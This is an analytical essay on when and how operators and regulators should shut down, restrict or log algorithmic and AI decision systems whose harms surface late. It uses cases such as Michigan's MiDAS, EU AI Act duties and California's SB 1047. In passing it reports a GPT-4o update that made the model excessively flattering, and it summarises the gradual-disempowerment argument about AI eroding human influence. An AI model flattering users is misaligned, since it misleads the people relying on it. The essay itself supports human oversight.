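The parallel has limits. In the textbook equation, β lies between zero and one because a tonne of a pollutant doesn't produce more of itself, but a wrongful debt grows with interest and a false statement multiplies when ten websites copy it. Carbon dioxide also leaves the air without anyone finding out who emitted it, while a wrongful refusal usually stays in force until an official finds that family's file. Removing any tonne of carbon dioxide does the same good, but correcting one family's refusal does nothing for other families. Scientists can measure the carbon dioxide in the air, whereas investigators have to piece together the stock of harm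 from an AI system using records.

### A worked example

Suppose a hospital group's model wrongly leaves 1,000 patients a month out of a preventive programme, and each of them falls ill 12 months later. An auditor discovers the fault in month 48, and the group shuts the model down in month 54 of a planned 120. For now, we count each illness once and ignore c and r.

By the time it is shut down, the model has made 54,000 wrong decisions. Of these, 42,000 have already done harm, and the other 12,000 are committed harm, which will appear over the next year. The shutdown prevents the 66,000 wrong decisions the model would have made in its last 66 months, or 55% of the 120,000 expected over its planned deployment. Shutting it down on the day of discovery would have prevented 6,000 more.

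Patients would keep falling ill at 1,000 a month for another year, until month 66, so anyone who watched only that number might wrongly conclude that the shutdown had failed.

The result changes dramatically if the model's use grows or shrinks. The table keeps the dates and the total of 120,000 the same.

| | Steady use | Use doubles every year | Use halves every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions by shutdown | 54,000 | 2,500 | 114,800 |
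| Of these, committed harm | 12,000 | 1,300 | 5,300 |
| Prevented by shutdown | 66,000 | 117,500 | 5,200 |
| Share prevented | 55% | 98% | 4% |
| Extra prevented by acting at discovery | 6,000 | 800 | 2,200 |

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that regulators who wait for better information may intervene too late to have much effect. This warning fits the shrinking system well, but in the growing one, a delay of four and a half years barely reduces the share of wrong decisions that a shutdown prevents, because most of them were still to come. An analyst can therefore learn little about a shutdown's value from the discovery lag without also knowing how use would have changed.

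The share of wrong decisions a shutdown can prevent also depends on how long the group had planned to use the model. With steady use, if the group had planned to replace the model in month 72, the shutdown would prevent 18,000 of 72,000 wrong decisions, or 25%. If the group had planned to keep the model for 20 years, the share would be 78%.

Committed harm can sometimes still be prevented. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a paper on defending computer systems, gives a condition that also applies here: the time to detect a problem plus the time to fix it must be shorter than the time until the harm. Suppose the hospital group starts reviewing files at the shutdown, takes four months, and then invites every patient who is still healthy into the programme. By then it is too late for about 4,000 of the 12,000, but the other 8,000 can still benefit. If the programme works for all of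 them, the review saves more people than shutting the model down six months earlier would have.

Restoring c and r also changes the share. Suppose wrongful debts begin at once and the same number is added every month. If each debt grows by 1% a month, net of repairs, a shutdown in month 54 removes only 40% of what people would have owed in month 120, because the oldest debts have grown the most. If each debt shrinks by 1% a month, the share is 69%. People may have suffered a lot even if little is owed at the end. If officials cancel a family's debt after eight years, the family has still lived with it all that time, so the analyst should also add up how long people were in debt.

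All these figures assume that someone stops the system. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) used two language models to classify reports of AI harm and found no stop of any kind in about 80% of 1,213 incidents. If the hospital model had the same 20% chance of being stopped, the number of wrong decisions we could expect to prevent, as estimated before launch, would be 13,200 instead of 66,000. This estimate is rough because a single incident is different from a system that makes decisions for years.

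### The replacement and the lost benefits

After a shutdown, somebody still has to make the decisions, and their mistakes must be subtracted from the number prevented. If the hospital group's doctors take over choosing patients and make 400 mistakes a month, they make 26,400 over the remaining 66 months, and the net number prevented falls from 66,000 to 39,600. If the doctors follow a checklist with the same flaw and make 1,000 mistakes a month, the shutdown prevents nothing, and if they make 1,200 a month, it increases the number of mistakes.

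The old process's error rate may not predict the replacement's, because the old process may no longer exist. Johnson and colleagues report that officials had to scramble to set up a new process when American courts ruled against algorithms that allocated home care. Frimpong adds that staff who have relied on a system may have lost the skill or confidence to decide without it. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models this loss and predicts that a society which delegated a skill to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover it. That prediction comes from the model's equations and is hard to apply to a benefits office, which can train new staff. Still, people may not immediately do as well as they did before.

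A replacement system can also have the same flaw. Johnson and colleagues describe how PredPol, the predictive-policing company, renamed itself Geolitica a month after the Los Angeles police stopped using its product. Another company, SoundThinking, acquired some of its technology in 2023 and still maintains versions of the software. Epic, by contrast, rebuilt its sepsis model with different inputs and a different target after investigators found faults in it, and recommended training the model on each hospital's own data. An analyst needs test results for the new version before deciding how much harm to subtract from the estimate.

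The shutdown also ends whatever good the system did. Suppose each wrong decision costs a person €2,000, the replacement makes 400 wrong decisions a month instead of 1,000, and the old system saved €500,000 a month in staff time. The shutdown prevents €1.2 million of harm a month and costs €500,000, for a net gain of €700,000 a month, or about €46 million over 66 months. If the old system had saved €1.5 million a month, the shutdown would cost more than it prevented. This calculation gives the operator's savings the same weight as the losses of the people wronged, which many people would reject. It also leaves out benefits and losses that are hard to price, so the analyst should list those separately.

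### Existing models of AI harm

Economists have built models that include most of these quantities, but they usually leave out the stock of past harm. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, compare a new technology's benefits and possible damage with the output of an old one. In their model, if the technology turns out to be harmful, each sector using it has some chance of being unable to switch back. They conclude that society should adopt such a technology gradually while it learns about the risk. But the modeled damage comes only from sectors still using the technology, so a sector that switches back leaves no one who still needs help.

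Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that people learn about harm by using AI. He finds that this can favour faster adoption, especially when people can reverse it. A simple version of the model shows how much this finding depends on leaving out the stock of harm. Suppose a system brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if harmful, also does damage of 3 in each period. Full use in the first period reveals whether the system is harmful, and if it is, it is then shut down.

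A harmless system is worth 2 in total and a harmful one is worth 1 − 3 = −2, so trying a system makes sense if the chance of harm is below 50%. If the first period's victims suffer another 3 in the second period even though the system is off, the harmful system is worth −5, and the highest acceptable chance of harm falls to 29%. If the harm also goes undiscovered until the second period is over, that limit falls to 22%. The case for learning from real use is therefore much weaker when harm lasts or surfaces late.

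*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes testing some systems in a controlled experiment before deciding whether to release or withdraw them. This would help with harms that appear quickly. A six-month trial of the hospital model would have ended before the first patient fell ill, so testers would have missed the harm unless they had checked the model's decisions against medical records.

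A formula in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reduces the severity of an AI agent's harmful action by the chance of detecting it in time multiplied by the chance of repairing it once detected. If both chances are 50%, the expected loss falls by a quarter. The formula is useful for a single bad trade, but it doesn't account for how a loss grows while undetected.

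The models of AI harm closest to a stock equation deal with human abilities. Two examples are *The enrichment paradox* and *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026). In the second, AI use can wear down people's capacity to handle unfamiliar problems, and private users adopt too much AI because they bear only part of that loss. *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) borrows the language of pollution but models a contest between a platform, producers and consumers instead of a growing stock of false text. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* lists compounding and delay but leaves their dynamics to future work. None of these papers estimates how many past victims remain after a shutdown.

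### Estimating the quantities from real records

Michigan's unemployment insurance agency kept better records than most operators. From October 2013 to August 2015, it used a computer program called MiDAS to identify suspected benefit fraud and set penalties, often with no human involved. The agency then stopped the automatic decisions and had trained staff make all fraud findings, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

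An analyst can estimate the flow of new harm by multiplying the number of decisions by the share that were wrong. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the agency's first review covered 22,427 of 53,633 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93%. At that point, the total number of wrongful findings could have been anywhere from 20,965, if all the unreviewed findings were right, to 52,171, if they were all wrong.

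Applying the 93% to everyone would have overstated the number of wrongful findings by a third, because that review covered only cases the computer had decided alone. The full review overturned 43,928 findings, or 69%, according to MIRS News Service. Among the 22,589 cases that had gone to an investigator, 44% were wrong. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) gives a total of 62,784 cases and reports that the review reversed 85% of them. The figures are consistent only if the 85% refers to the roughly 40,000 cases without an investigator, because 43,928 reversals are 70% of 62,784.

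Over the 23 months, the program therefore contributed to about 1,900 wrongful findings a month. That rate might not have continued. The agency recorded more than 26,000 fraud cases in 2014, over five times the yearly average (Michigan Public, 2015). But MiDAS also searched six years of earlier claims, some from 2007, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*, so part of the 2014 figure was probably a backlog that it could work through only once.

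When use is growing, the analyst should estimate the amount of use and the harm per use separately. In a case study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that total harm had risen but harm per use had fallen, because use had grown faster than total harm. Multiplying last year's harm by the growth in use would have given too high a forecast.

**The replacement.** The investigators' 44% error rate is the best available guide to how often staff would be wrong after August 2015, but it is a rough one. Staff might do better without seeing the program's flags, and the cases sent to investigators may have differed from the rest. The table combines this error rate with two assumptions about the number of cases.

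| Per year after August 2015 | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings if automatic decisions had continued | 5,000 | 26,000 |
| Wrongful findings among them (70%) | 3,500 | 18,200 |
| Wrongful findings by staff instead (44% of 5,000) | 2,200 | 2,200 |
| Wrongful findings prevented | 1,300 | 16,000 |

The high estimate is twelve times the low one, and almost all of the difference comes from the backlog. Counting how many of the 2014 cases concerned old claims would narrow the range more than another review of error rates. When many inputs are uncertain, an analyst can vary them together. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which compares ways of releasing powerful AI models, does this with 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. The resulting range covers only the uncertainties the analyst thought to include.

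**The growth of existing harm.** When a debt grows, c should include the interest but not the penalty, which belongs in a(t) because preventing the decision prevents the penalty too. David Vela learned four years after he went back to work that the agency had accused him of taking $6,500 in benefits he wasn't owed. Penalties and interest had raised the bill to more than $25,000, Michigan Public (2017) reported. Michigan charged a penalty of two or four times the overpayment. A penalty of twice the overpayment would have raised the bill to $19,500 at once, leaving growth of only about 6% a year over the four years. Treating the whole increase as steady growth would put c at about 40% a year.

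**The rate of repair.** Refund and appeal records show how quickly an agency reverses its decisions, and payroll records show how long it keeps taking money. Michigan continued to seize wages and tax refunds after the automatic decisions ended. According to the Associated Press (2017), a federal judge approved an agreement to halt collection 17 months later, in January 2017. The state then had 45 days to comply. Bridge Michigan described a worker, Jason Doss, who was still checking his bank account every week to see whether the deductions had stopped.

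The $20.8 million in refunds that the agency announced in August 2017 is a poor measure of the total damage because it left out families' further losses. SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* notes that the agency's penalty and interest fund had grown from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, but the fund also included money from people who had committed fraud. For people already accused, halting collection in August 2015 would have prevented more harm than ending the automatic decisions did.

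## Deciding whether to shut the system down, restrict it or leave it running

An operator that learns its system may be harming people must decide more than when to switch it off, as Michigan's continued debt collection shows. Its options range from issuing a warning to deleting the model, and the best choice depends mainly on whether the operator knows what is causing the harm.

### From a warning to a withdrawal

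The mildest measure is to warn the people who use the system. A hospital can tell its doctors that a model underestimates the needs of patients who have had little care in the past. This costs almost nothing and can work if the doctors have other information and time to look at it. A warning doesn't help a rejected job applicant, who never sees the score.

The operator can also have staff check decisions before they take effect. Johnson and colleagues cite research on social workers who overrode a screening tool and so reduced disparities in the final outcomes. But people tend to trust a computer's answer, and staff can add their own bias, as they did when they chose which Dutch students to visit. The model at the invented housing office wrongly refuses 50 households a month. If caseworkers review every refusal and catch 60% of the mistakes, the office will still wrongly refuse 20 households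 a month, and it will also have to pay for the reviews.

An operator that knows which part of the system is at fault can disable that part. Jordan's cash-assistance agency stopped using its algorithm to set the size of payments but kept using it to choose households. Removing a single input is less reliable, because other inputs can act as proxies for it, as they did for origin in the Dutch student grant score.

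Returning to an earlier version works when an update caused the fault and the operator has kept the old version. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and reversed the update within days. Returning to an earlier version would not have helped in most of the cases that took years to discover, because those systems were faulty from the start.

Suspension stops all new decisions, whatever the cause of the fault, and lets the operator restart the system later. It costs more because somebody else has to make the decisions, and it can reduce the pressure to find out what went wrong, as it did when Sweden's data protection authority closed its inspection of the benefits agency's model.

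Withdrawal is permanent and makes sense when repairs keep failing or nobody can show that the system works. Johnson and colleagues add that no repair would satisfy critics who object to a system's existence, as some do with predictive policing. For products sold to others, the EU's AI Act distinguishes withdrawal from recall. A withdrawal keeps the system from reaching new customers, while a recall takes it back from existing customers or disables it for them. A company that only withdraws a faulty hiring tool leaves it running at every employer that has already bought it.

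| What the operator knows | Measure to start with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has made a plausible but unconfirmed complaint | Check a random sample of decisions within weeks | The sample is too small to reveal a rare fault |
| The system does harm, and one feature or update causes it | Disable the feature or return to the earlier version, then test again | Other inputs produce the same result |
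| The system does harm, the cause is unknown, and staff can take over | Suspend the system | Staff make the same mistakes |
| The system does harm, the cause is unknown, and people depend on it | Keep it running with human review of every adverse decision while preparing a replacement | The temporary arrangement becomes permanent |
| Repairs have failed, or nobody can show that the system works | Withdraw it and recall the copies | Some customers keep using it |

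An unconfirmed complaint can also justify suspension. Suppose a suspension costs €200,000 a month in staff time and would prevent €1 million of harm a month if the complaint is right. The operator should suspend the system if the chance that the complaint is right exceeds 20%, the cost of suspension divided by the harm it would prevent. The threshold should be lower if victims can't recover from the harm. Checking a hundred files first might cost very little and give a much better estimate of that chance.

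### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has gone further than shutdown in several cases by requiring companies to delete their models or algorithms. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum, a photo app that the FTC accused of misleading users about facial recognition, to delete the models it had developed from users' photos and videos. Under a 2022 settlement, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy any algorithms derived from data its Kurbo app had collected from children without parental consent.

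The reasoning is that a company shouldn't keep the benefit of data it obtained unlawfully. If it had to delete only the data, it could keep a model trained on them.

The FTC's 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is closer to a case of late discovery. The FTC alleged that the company's facial recognition had wrongly identified thousands of customers as likely shoplifters or troublemakers. The order banned Rite Aid from using the technology for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and any models derived from them. Rite Aid had stopped using the system in 2020, so the order did not end any ongoing harm, but it prevented the company from turning the same system back on.

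Deleting a model can't undo a false accusation that it led to, and can make it harder to prove the accusation was false, because a customer who sues later may need the model to show why it flagged her. A regulator that orders deletion could have an independent body keep a sealed copy until the time for claims has passed. Deletion is also a poor remedy when a company obtained its data lawfully. That was presumably the case with the American hospital model, which its developer could correct using similar data.

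### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act divides responsibility for high-risk systems between providers, which develop them or sell them under their own name, and deployers, which use them. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services.

The European Commission's text of Article 14 requires a system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it and can disregard or reverse a single output. The article doesn't specify when they must do so.

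*Article 20*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires a provider that has "reason to consider" that its system breaks the Act to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. If the provider becomes aware that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities. Under *Article 26* of the same text, deployers that have reason to consider that a system may present such a risk even when they follow the instructions must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay.

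"Reason to consider" is a lower standard than proof. If this rule had applied in Sweden in 2018, the benefits agency would have found it hard to justify keeping its model after its supervisory body's report, and might have suspended it seven years earlier than it did. The rule would have made much less difference before that report.

Both duties to act depend on somebody noticing a problem, but providers must monitor their systems whether or not anyone complains. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires them to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. This may be the Act's most useful duty for finding harms that would otherwise stay hidden, but a provider can monitor the wrong thing, such as how accurately the American hospital model predicted costs. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

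None of these duties has much practical effect yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the 2026 Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act, postponed Articles 20 and 26 to the same dates as the stop function, in December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type of system. Article 72 is in a different chapter and has formally applied since August 2026. But in a presentation that the Council of the European Union circulated as *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission explained that no system counts as high-risk until the postponed rules apply, so the Act's other duties for high-risk systems apply to nobody until then. The Commission gave Article 86 as its example, but the same reasoning covers Article 72.

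Older systems get even more time. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act covers a high-risk system already in use on the start date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer that installs a hiring model in 2026 and never redesigns it may never have to comply, which gives the employer a reason to leave a faulty design alone. This is a serious gap for harms discovered late, because they come from systems that have been running for some time.

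### California's shutdown bill

In August 2024, California's legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down. Developers would have needed this capability before they began training a model. The bill would initially have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations, as well as some expensive modified versions of them.

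A "full shutdown" meant ending the training and operation of the model and of every copy or modified version that the developer controlled. It did not cover copies that other people had downloaded and ran themselves. The developer also had to describe in advance the conditions under which it would order a full shutdown, review its safety plan every year and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill also required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off the resources used to train an advanced model.

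The bill targeted sudden disasters. It defined critical harm as mass casualties from certain weapons, at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or autonomous conduct by a model, or other harms of comparable severity. It would not have covered the Dutch and Swedish risk-scoring systems, which were far too small and cheap.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data, but he did not mention the shutdown duty. His argument is strong for harms discovered late, because many of the known cases involve small models in important roles. It is a weaker reason to exempt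 the largest models from a shutdown duty, since the state could have regulated the smaller ones too.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days of discovering them. It does not require developers to be able to shut a model down. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage, so a small harm repeated across millions of decisions would not normally qualify.

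### Whether a mandatory shutdown power is worth having

The best argument for a shutdown power is that it works before anyone understands the fault. An operator can keep a biased score from affecting anyone else by no longer using it, while repairing the score requires finding the cause, changing the system and showing that the change worked. A regulator that can order a shutdown also has more influence over an operator that refuses to hand over data.

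Sceptics can reply that when a system causes harm slowly, its operators usually have the power to stop it but don't know about the harm. In the housing example, an immediate shutdown after the ombudsman's report would have spared 450 households. Discovering the fault a year earlier would have spared 600, even with the same nine-month delay before shutdown. If a legislature can pay for only one improvement, better testing may do more good than a faster shutdown.

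The Swedish case supports both sides. Better testing could have shortened the five years before discovery. The agency could have shut the system down at any time, so shortening the seven years after discovery would have required a duty to stop or a regulator willing to enforce one.

A shutdown can also harm people who depend on the system. The US National Eating Disorders Association took down its chatbot in May 2023, just as it was closing its staffed helpline, so people looking for support lost both. The association was right to remove a chatbot that gave dangerous advice, but closing the helpline first made the removal more harmful. A benefits office that switches off its only payment system may leave thousands of families without money. The California bill directed developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

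The worse the alternatives are, the harder it is to stop a system that is doing serious damage. An operator that lets its alternatives disappear can cite their absence as a reason to keep the system running. This is a good reason to prepare a replacement, but it doesn't justify leaving operators without the power to shut the system down.

### Slow harms with no clear moment to stop

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) takes the sceptical argument much further. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want.

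Each decision to rely more on AI could look sensible at the time. A company that automates its accounts saves money, and one that refuses may lose customers to cheaper competitors. A government that relies on AI advice may make better decisions this year. But over decades, people could permanently lose their influence over these institutions, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

If many AI systems together reduce people's influence, a shutdown power may never have an obvious use. No single system would cause the harm, so stopping any one of them would achieve little and would put its operator at a disadvantage. By the time the loss of influence was obvious, people might depend on AI for food, money and security, and those who wanted to stop might no longer be able to.

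One reply is that people can keep influence without working. In many countries, pensioners vote, own property and do well. This shows that paid work isn't the only source of power, but the evidence is limited because pensioners live in societies that still depend on other people's work.

A better reply is that governments could act on measurable warning signs instead of waiting for an obvious moment. They could choose these signs now, such as a sharp fall in workers' share of national income or a rise in the share of court rulings that no person reviews. If a sign crossed its threshold, the government would restrict further automation in that area until it had investigated. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring the loss of human influence and limiting the influence of AI. This would remove the need for an obvious moment but not the pressure of competition, since a country that stopped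 alone would still be at a disadvantage. The paper's argument also concerns a future that nobody can yet test, so it supports starting to measure more strongly than it supports any particular threshold.

### Making a shutdown happen earlier

Most systems run until somebody proves they should stop. A permission that expires reverses this, because the operator has to show at regular intervals that the system should continue. In an invented scheme, the housing office's permission lasts two years and each renewal audit has a 50% chance of finding the fault. Then:

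average time in use = time between renewals / chance that an audit finds the fault

The model would run for four years on average and wrongly refuse 2,400 households, compared with 3,700 in the original example. With annual renewals, it would run for two years and wrongly refuse 1,200.

The formula assumes that every audit has a fresh chance of finding the fault. If auditors repeat a test that can't detect it, the model will pass every time. The Swedish agency's own fairness test was so lenient that annual renewals based on it might have achieved nothing. The regulator should therefore choose the test and change it from time to time. Frequent audits also produce false alarms. If each audit has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a harmless system, the chance of at least one failure in ten audits is about 40%. A failed audit should lead to a suspension and a second test before anyone withdraws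 the system for good.

Approvals in other fields already expire. The European Union normally authorises a new medicine for five years and, after one renewal, indefinitely. The AI Act limits certificates from independent assessors to four or five years, but providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own products and need no such certificate. Article 26 is stricter for police who use facial recognition or similar technology to search for a suspect after the event. They usually need authorisation from a court or other authority within 48 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to that use, even if nobody has shown that the search harmed anyone.

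Scheduled re-audits are easier to introduce than expiring permissions because the system keeps running while the auditors work. But the system also keeps running if an agency postpones the audit for three years, whereas it would have to stop if its permission expired.

An operator can also decide in advance what will trigger a shutdown, as the California bill would have required. Michigan's agency could have decided to review 100 fraud findings every month and suspend the program if more than 20 were wrong. At the program's overall error rate, the first review would have found about 70 mistakes, and the agency would have suspended the program almost two years earlier, sparing tens of thousands of people. Managers also find it harder to dismiss a trigger that they agreed to before they had a system to defend.

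This works for mistakes a reviewer can recognise in a single file. Finding a disparity like the one in Dutch student grants requires comparing groups, and the trigger has to allow for chance differences between small samples.

A staged release limits the damage while the operator looks for faults. If Michigan had begun with a tenth of its cases, it would have made about 190 wrongful findings a month instead of 1,900. Choosing the cases at random also gives the operator a comparison group. But as with a controlled trial, each stage has to last longer than the harm takes to appear.

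Finally, the operator can keep using its old process for a small share of cases. Suppose the housing office receives 10,000 applications a month and sends a random 5% to caseworkers who never see the model's result. At an extra €40 per application, this costs €20,000 a month. The caseworkers stay in practice, so the office can suspend the model without leaving applicants stranded.

The comparison could also reveal a large fault but would probably miss this one. If caseworkers refuse about 20% of applications, a year of results would have a margin of error of about one percentage point, while the model's 50 wrongful refusals a month raise the refusal rate by only half a point. The office would learn more by having the same caseworkers re-examine a sample of the model's refusals each month to find households that should have received the subsidy.

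## Keeping the records needed to find everyone affected

After an operator stops a harmful system, it still has to find the people the system harmed. Michigan's unemployment agency could overturn 43,928 fraud findings because it had kept the files. If an operator has no such files, the people harmed may have to come forward themselves, as parents had to in the Dutch childcare benefits affair.

The most useful file is a decision log, which lists the person, date, model version, inputs, output and action taken for each decision.

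### Why the log has to come before the discovery

An operator can't write the log after it discovers a flaw, because the facts will have changed. Suppose the invented housing office refused a family in 2019 and wants to check the refusal in 2023. By then the family has moved, a child has left home and the mother earns more. If the office's database holds only current details, rerunning the model on them won't show whether the 2019 refusal was right.

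*Record Sufficiency* (2026) argues that a reader should be able to understand a decision from one record, made when the organisation issued the decision. Asking a model for its reasons later is no substitute. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes recording a decision from having a model invent a rationale afterwards.

The operator also can't predict which details will matter, so it should record every input the model used. The table shows what each part of the log is for.

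| Field | What the operator can't do without it |
|---|---|
| Person | Contact anyone |
| Date | Tell which decisions fall in the faulty period |
| Model version | Separate the faulty version's decisions from the others |
| Inputs as they then stood | Rerun the decision |
| Score | Check that the rerun reproduces the original result |
| Threshold | Tell whether a corrected score would have changed the decision |
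| Human action | Tell whether staff followed the score or overrode it |
| Later outcome | Measure how often the system was wrong |
| Recipients of the result | Correct copies in other organisations' files |

These fields are often stored in different places. The software that runs the model may record the version and score, while another program records the rules that turned the score into a decision. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) surveyed more than 25 formats for recording automated decisions and found that none captured everything, and that the closest one left out human overrides. An operator could give each decision an ID number and use it in every system, so that staff can join the records later.

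### Tracing a fault through 180,000 decisions

In an invented example, a regional health service uses a model to choose patients for a diabetes prevention course. The model scores each patient once, at a rate of 10,000 patients a month, and the service invites everyone who scores 70 or more. Version 3 of the model runs for 18 months. An engineer then discovers that one input, the number of doctor's appointments in the past year, left out video appointments and counted cancelled ones throughout that time. More appointments meant a higher score, so patients who used video scored too low and those who cancelled scored too high.

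The service first selects all 180,000 decisions that version 3 made. It selects by version rather than date because some clinics may have switched to the next version late. It then reruns the model on the original inputs. If the scores don't match those in the log, the service has the wrong copy of the model or the data and can't trust any further result. If they match, it corrects the appointment data using the clinics' calendars, reruns the model and applies the same threshold.

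| | Corrected score 70 or more | Corrected score below 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Original score 70 or more | 14,400 (unchanged) | 3,600 (wrongly selected) |
| Original score below 70 | 5,400 (wrongly passed over) | 156,600 (unchanged) |

The fault made no difference to 171,000 patients, or 95%. The log also shows that doctors had invited 600 of the 5,400 patients on their own initiative, which leaves 4,800 to contact.

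Two details could change these numbers. If the course had only 1,000 places a month, the service should take the people with the 1,000 highest corrected scores each month instead of everyone above 70. If developers trained version 3 on the same faulty appointment counts, the model will have learned to give appointments the wrong weight. Correcting the input won't fix that, so the service should also retrain the model on corrected data and rescore everyone.

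The 4,800 patients are unlikely to complain. They never applied for the course, and nobody told them that a model had considered them for it. A patient who develops diabetes three years later has no reason to suspect a miscounted video appointment. The service could therefore receive no complaints at all and still have thousands of people to find. (In a fraud check, the people wrongly selected are the ones harmed, and they at least know that an investigator came.)

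Now suppose the service deletes its logs after six months and discovers the fault on version 3's last day. It still has logs of 60,000 decisions, which cover about 1,800 of the 5,400 patients wrongly passed over. For the previous year it has only a list of the patients it invited. Leaving aside the doctors' own invitations, the service can use that list to rule out 12,000 people, but 108,000 remain in doubt. About 3,600 of them, or one in 30, should have been invited, but the service can't tell which. If it discovers the fault six months after version 3's last day, it will have no logs of that version's decisions and 162,000 patients in doubt.

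Other records can narrow the search. Only patients with a video appointment could have scored too low, so if the calendars show that 27,000 of the 108,000 had one, the service can rule out the rest. About 13% of those 27,000 should have received an invitation, and since the course does no harm, the service could invite them all. A benefits office that owed each victim thousands of euros would find it much harder to justify paying everyone who might have been affected.

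Keeping complete records for only a sample of people would not be enough to find everyone affected. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes levels of logging that range from a few required fields to the full context of a decision. If the health service kept full records for a random 5% of patients, it would have records for about 270 of the patients wrongly passed over. It could use them to estimate the total at between 4,800 and 6,000, which is good enough for an audit, but it could identify only the patients in the sample.

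Storage costs are a poor reason to keep less data. At two kilobytes a record, all 180,000 decisions take up 360 megabytes, which would fit on a phone.

### How long the law requires organisations to keep logs

The table shows estimates of how much of an organisation's logs would be left when someone discovers a harm, if the organisation deleted them as soon as the law allows. The estimates assume that it makes the same number of decisions every month. Five years is about the median discovery lag in the ten cases compared earlier, and twelve years is the lag for the Dutch student grant checks.

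| Rule | What it covers | Minimum | Decisions on record after 5 years | After 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | 6 months | 10% | 4% |
| US federal employment rules | Private employers' job applications and personnel records | 1 year | 20% | 8% |
| US Regulation B | Consumer credit applications and the information used to judge them | 25 months | 42% | 17% |
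| California's employment rules | Employment records, including automated-decision data | 4 years | 80% | 33% |

The California rule took effect on 1 October 2025, according to the California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). J. J. Keller, a compliance company, says that the previous minimum was two years and that the new one also applies to hiring firms acting for an employer. The two federal rules are decades old and apply whether or not an organisation uses AI, so they don't guarantee that it keeps a record of a model's version or threshold.

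Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, points out that the EU's AI Act requires providers to keep a system's technical documents for ten years (Article 18), but logs of what it did for a minimum of only six months. Five years after launch, a regulator could read how a system was meant to work but might not be able to find out whom it had refused. Article 26, as reproduced by SpringLex (2024), also requires deployers to keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose. A regulator could argue that six months is too short when errors take years to surface. But under the same sentence of Article 26, other laws take precedence, especially those on data protection.

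The Act also does not specify which fields most logs must contain. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, so that organisations can identify risks and major changes and monitor performance. Finding the people affected is not one of the stated purposes. The article lists required fields only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, and not for hiring or credit systems. For biometric identification, it requires the input data only for searches that produced a match.

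A technical standard could fill this gap, but Mahale found that the Commission's request for one simply requires it to cover everything in Article 12. A draft standard on logging was open for comment until 20 August 2026 and could be more specific than the request.

The Omnibus postponed these EU duties, along with the stop function requirement, until December 2027 at the earliest. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to expect another delay, because lawmakers chose fixed dates instead of waiting for the standards. According to the text of the Omnibus on EUR-Lex, the exemption for older systems also covers units sold after the start date, as long as the developer lawfully sold at least one unit of the same type and model before then and the design stays the same.

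According to Mahale, Article 86 has given people a right to an explanation of certain AI-assisted decisions since August 2026, but nobody yet has to keep the records behind those decisions. On the Commission's reading, the right has not taken effect yet either. Under both readings, a person refused by an AI system before December 2027 may find that the Act did not require anyone to keep a log.

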